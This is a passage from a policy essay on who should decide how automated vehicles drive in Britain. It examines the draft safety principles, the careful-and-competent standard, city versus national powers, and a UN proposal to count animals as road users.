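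The Act also requires a statement of safety principles, and the transport secretary must have particular regard to it when applying the test. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that Britain's roads are safer with them than without them. The June draft contains ten principles. The second column below gives one decision that each principle would leave to somebody else, usually the company.

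| Draft principle | A decision it leaves open |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow traffic law and the Highway Code | When to cross a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry |
| 2. Keep control of the vehicle at all times | How sharply to brake with a frail passenger aboard |
| 3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards | How likely a hidden child must be before the vehicle slows |
| 4. Adapt to the road and the weather | How much rain calls for a lower speed |
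| 5. Behave predictably | What to signal to somebody waiting to cross |
| 6. Improve road safety for all | How much extra risk one group may bear |
| 7. Interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk | How much room to leave a cyclist |
| 8. Interact safely with the emergency services | What to do if a person directing traffic may not be an officer |
| 9. Operate only within designed limits | Where to stop when the vehicle nears them |
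| 10. Take account of the territory | Whose driving to use as a model |

The draft does not rank its ten principles, although they can conflict. A taxi that crosses a solid line to give a cyclist more room, for example, follows the seventh principle at the expense of the first. The CDEI's operational concept would have required the company to state an order of priority and publish at least a summary of it.

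The sixth principle comes closest to the argument about consent. In its commentary, the Department for Transport says better road safety overall should not come at the expense of any group. The principle itself is weaker because it covers only a "disproportionate" increase in risk to a group. Suppose a fleet halves injuries to people in cars but raises injuries to cyclists by 5%. The commentary appears to rule this out, but under the principle a company could argue that the 5% increase is proportionate. Cyclists would be better protected if the department put the wording of its commentary into the principle.

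Under the tenth principle, the human drivers whose data a company uses should be sufficiently representative of sober, attentive and law-abiding British drivers. Developers have mostly made this choice of drivers in private. The principle should keep the worst habits out of a comparison, but a driver who meets this standard can still pass closer than a cyclist would like.

### "Careful and competent"

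The draft sets the standard at that of a careful and competent human driver, the lowest the Act allows. The Law Commissions, which reviewed the law before Parliament changed it, had also considered requiring vehicles to be as safe as a driver who never causes a crash, or safer than the average driver. The department considers careful and competent a higher standard than average, because average drivers include people who are drunk, distracted or careless. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents favoured it and 39% opposed it.

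The department also commissioned six public workshops in three places. Participants moderately supported the standard, and accepted it more readily once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. Many found its wording ambiguous. They described careful driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed, rather than statistics. One person suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark, and others liked the idea.

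The workshops probably influenced how the government explains the standard more than the standard itself. An earlier government had already proposed "competent and careful", and the drafters of the UN rules had adopted similar words. The department cites alignment with those rules as a reason not to set a higher standard. It also expects a higher standard to delay deployment and its safety benefits. That is a fair argument if the benefits are real and reach the people who bear the risk as well as the passengers.

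Some people wanted a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department replied that early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet one. For example, suppose careful drivers have one serious collision every 10 million miles, and a pilot fleet of 100 taxis drives 100 miles per vehicle each day, or 3.65 million miles a year in total. Even if the fleet were twice as dangerous as a careful driver, it would have a 48% chance of finishing the year without a serious collision.

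This is a good reason not to use a collision target when first authorising a vehicle, but a weaker reason for having no numbers later, when fleets are larger. The Act requires the transport secretary to report every year on how well authorised vehicles perform, including whether they are consistent with the principles. If the report gave only a national total, it could hide one company's poor record. For example, a firm with 900 taxis might pass too close to a cyclist once in every 1,000 passes, and a firm with 100 taxis might do so five times. If all the taxis made equally many passes, the combined rate would be 1.4 per 1,000, close to the better firm's record. The report would be much more useful if it gave figures for each company and each group of road users.

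### What the draft leaves out

Explainability is not among the ten principles. The department agrees that it matters but thinks other parts of the regulatory system should deal with it, along with cyber security. The CDEI's paper reports a survey of 4,860 people in Britain in which 91% agreed that companies must be able to explain what their vehicles do. A separate rule could meet that demand just as well, but until one exists, a company could satisfy the ten principles without being able to explain why its taxi left a cyclist 60 centimetres of space.

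The draft also omits the moment when a car hands the driving back to its user-in-charge. The department's reason is that the statement concerns whether the vehicle can drive itself. It has asked about handovers separately in *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a UK government call for evidence that covers users-in-charge and requests to take over. Somebody keeping a list of transferred decisions would therefore need two documents to follow one journey, and neither might cover a question about a car that drives well but hands over badly.

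In September, the *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) from ITS UK, an industry membership body for transport technology, supported the draft as a strong and sensible foundation. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have published its response to the consultation or a final statement.

China's new mandatory standard shows that a public authority can decide how automated vehicles must behave, as well as list the decisions they face. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, if the user of a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The system must let the user intervene and turn on the hazard lights, and nobody can reactivate it until the vehicle has been restarted.

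A Chinese driver can find out what her car should do, while a British driver will have to wait for further rules. But a national rule could contain the same kind of error as Cruise's rule on pulling over after a crash. The error would then apply to every manufacturer, and companies would have less freedom to correct it.

### Which public authority?

Public bodies other than a national ministry also have a claim to keep the list. The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (October 2026), a report by its transport committee, describes how little control the city has. The government decides whether companies may test vehicles on London's streets, and Transport for London (TfL) has no say in that decision. The government also issues permits for driverless passenger services, but TfL must consent first. TfL already licenses ordinary taxis, and the committee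 wants the government to transfer the new powers to it as well.

A ministry would find it hard to spot several of its concerns. The vehicles on trial are not wheelchair accessible, and the companies plan to run them without a driver who could help a disabled passenger aboard. The vehicles might also delay buses or add to pollution outside schools. TfL has promised guidance on how it will decide whether to consent, but has not said when. Because TfL can consent only once, it would have no obvious way to object if an operator later changed where its taxis wait.

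The two levels of government also read the safety evidence differently. The Department for Transport cites Waymo research that found its vehicles had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles, but notes that the result may not apply to other operators or to Britain. The London Assembly committee heard doubts about operators' claims from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when driverless taxis arrived there. The committee remains unconvinced that American results will carry over to London's complex streets. Both positions are reasonable, since Waymo's data are good evidence about the places where it collected them. Waymo could help settle the question by reporting its London results in the same form.

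National and city authorities are each better placed to handle some entries on the list. Passing distance should be set nationally, because a taxi should not treat a cyclist differently when she crosses a borough boundary. The city should handle waiting places and access to the hospital entrance.

### How an outsider asks for an entry

A public list is fairer than a company's only if people who aren't usually involved can add to it. A recent request to change the UN's rules for automated driving is a useful test of whether they can. In May 2026, Sentient Futures, a group founded in 2023 to promote the welfare of all sentient beings, asked the UN's experts to include animals in the definition of "other road user".

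According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the experts discussing the proposal noted that the draft already listed animals' behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some pointed out that the definition was critical to the whole text and asked whether a vehicle would have to respond to insects. The experts postponed the question to a July meeting in Brussels, so the rules went to the vote in June without the change.

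The insect objection is a good one. A definition triggers duties throughout a regulation, and a car that braked for every moth would be dangerous. Three proposals for the July meeting took a more modest route through the guidance that accompanies the rules:

- One would interpret "other road user" to include sentient beings who cannot be expected to respond predictably to signals or traffic rules, "such as children and animals". Companies would have to cover them in the safety case where they were relevant to the vehicle's operating conditions (GlobalAutoRegs).
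- Another would add animals to the examples of what a vehicle may meet in test scenarios (GlobalAutoRegs).
- The last would add animals and children to the examples of safety-relevant objects, including when they are beside the road or under the vehicle (GlobalAutoRegs).

Limiting the duty to relevant cases solves most of the problem with insects, though a reader could still wonder whether a bee is sentient. The words "under the vehicle" could also help people as well as animals, because a company that took them seriously would have to ask how its taxi checks for a child or a cat before it moves off.

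The question already matters for vehicles in service. *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night* (Popa, 2026) reported this admission by Tesla's chief executive in October, two days before EU governments were due to vote on approving the same camera-only system. Once animals are on the list, a company has to record that it accepted this limit and why.

It is not yet clear whether the proposals will succeed. The UN's vehicle-standards forum was due to consider the guidance in November and could adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Changing the rules themselves would take longer. GlobalAutoRegs lists January 2028 as the deadline for interim draft amendments, with the final drafts due a year later. An outsider who spoke up in May 2026 could therefore wait ten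 months for non-binding guidance and more than two and a half years for the final draft of a binding rule.

British animal lovers tried a different route, petitioning for a rule for human drivers. The UK Parliament petition *Legislate to require drivers to report collisions with cats* gathered 189,192 signatures. The government replied in February 2026 that it had no plans to change the law, but the petition had enough signatures for Parliament to schedule a debate in October. A petition can show that many people care about an issue, which Sentient Futures could not show in a meeting of vehicle experts. Unlike Sentient Futures, though, a petition's supporters have no part in drafting the rule.

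Outside groups seem to benefit from having allies. The road-safety group ETSC, for example, made its October proposals on handing control back to the user jointly with four governments. Outside groups also need permission to attend, and *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) records that one more organisation received a provisional invitation in June. A bus driver with a good question is unlikely to get that far, and would find a national committee with lay members and public minutes much easier to reach.

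### Slow, uninformed and open to pressure

The most common objection is that public bodies are too slow, and the UN timetable supports it. Waymo took eight weeks to fix its school-bus fault without a committee, and cars with the fault might have stayed on the road longer if a committee had had to approve the fix first.

As a rule of thumb, the CDEI proposed that a company submit a revised safety case if an update extended what the system could do, or changed the priority between rules in a way that might shift risk between groups of road users. A new way of planning paths that saved energy would not require one. Regulators would not have to approve every update, which answers much of the objection. But the rule would probably have missed the Waymo release that caused the school-bus failures, because that release did not change the written priorities. Whether a company must submit a revised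 safety case should therefore depend on how the vehicle behaves in tests as well as on which rule the engineers edited. Companies could release urgent fixes at once, and the regulator could review them afterwards.

A second objection is that outsiders don't understand the software. Lay committee members can't tell whether a network has learned to pass cyclists too closely, and regulators may struggle to hire people who can. This is a strong objection to having outsiders judge why a vehicle behaved as it did, but a much weaker one to having them decide how long passengers should wait so that a cyclist has more room, because engineers have no special expertise in that.

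People without access to the code can also find important gaps. The safety group ETSC pointed out in its *Response to the draft implementing act on certain automated driving systems (ADS)* that most tests in the draft EU rules involved other vehicles, and that the draft did not systematically include wheelchair users. Regulators can judge a vehicle by its driving, too. Britain's driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have adapted driving examiners' framework to assess automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering something similar for automated lane keeping. It defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners, which is far more specific than Britain's phrase. Neither method would reliably reveal a rare fault, so regulators would still need the company's data and the power to require the company to rerun a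 scene.

Political pressure is harder to answer. A minister may be tempted to approve a vehicle early to attract investment, or may ban a useful service after a single crash for fear of headlines. The British committee would have had limited protection from either pressure, because the CDEI wanted it to sit inside the Department for Transport, managed by the unit that also runs the government's consultation on the safety principles. The CDEI cited the Boeing 737 Max crashes as a warning that close ties between regulators and industry can lead to complacency and regulatory capture.

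Companies also apply pressure. ETSC's *Drivers to be responsible for lane changes made by driver assistance systems* describes how a proposal from AVERE, a body representing electric-car makers including Tesla, became the basis of a UN working group's draft on lane changes that a car starts by itself. The draft even covered what the car should do if it mistakenly steered into a cycle lane. Regulators later resisted part of what carmakers wanted by limiting these features to motorways "for now", according to ETSC's *UN working party cautious on driving features that blur the lines* (2025).

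The case shows that a public process can start from an industry text. It also shows why the process should be public. ETSC could trace the proposal because the working group published its documents, whereas outsiders cannot follow an argument between a company's safety lead and its sales director. A committee would be harder to ignore if Parliament created it by law, it published its advice before the minister decided, and the minister had to respond to it in writing.

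These replies make a better case for public control over some entries than over all of them. An authority should decide how to share risk between groups, because the people affected can vote out a government but not a company. It has much less reason to choose cameras or tune brakes. The table compares how supporters of each view might apply it to an entry on passing cyclists.

| Stage | Task | If the manufacturer keeps the list | If a public body keeps the list |
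|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | Propose the entry | The company's engineers, after talking to cyclists | The company, a regulator, a committee member or a cyclist |
| Authorisation | Approve it | A senior manager, while the authority checks the safety case | The authority, after the committee publishes its advice |
| Operator licensing | Adapt it to a city | The developer and the taxi operator | The licensing body, with the city's consent |
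| Monitoring | Audit it | Internal and outside auditors, using the company's records | The regulator, comparing data from every company |
| Response and change | Update it | The company, sometimes within days | The company for urgent fixes, and the authority for any change that shifts risk between groups |
| Withdrawal | Close and preserve it | The company, for as long as it exists | The authority, which keeps its copy if the company fails |
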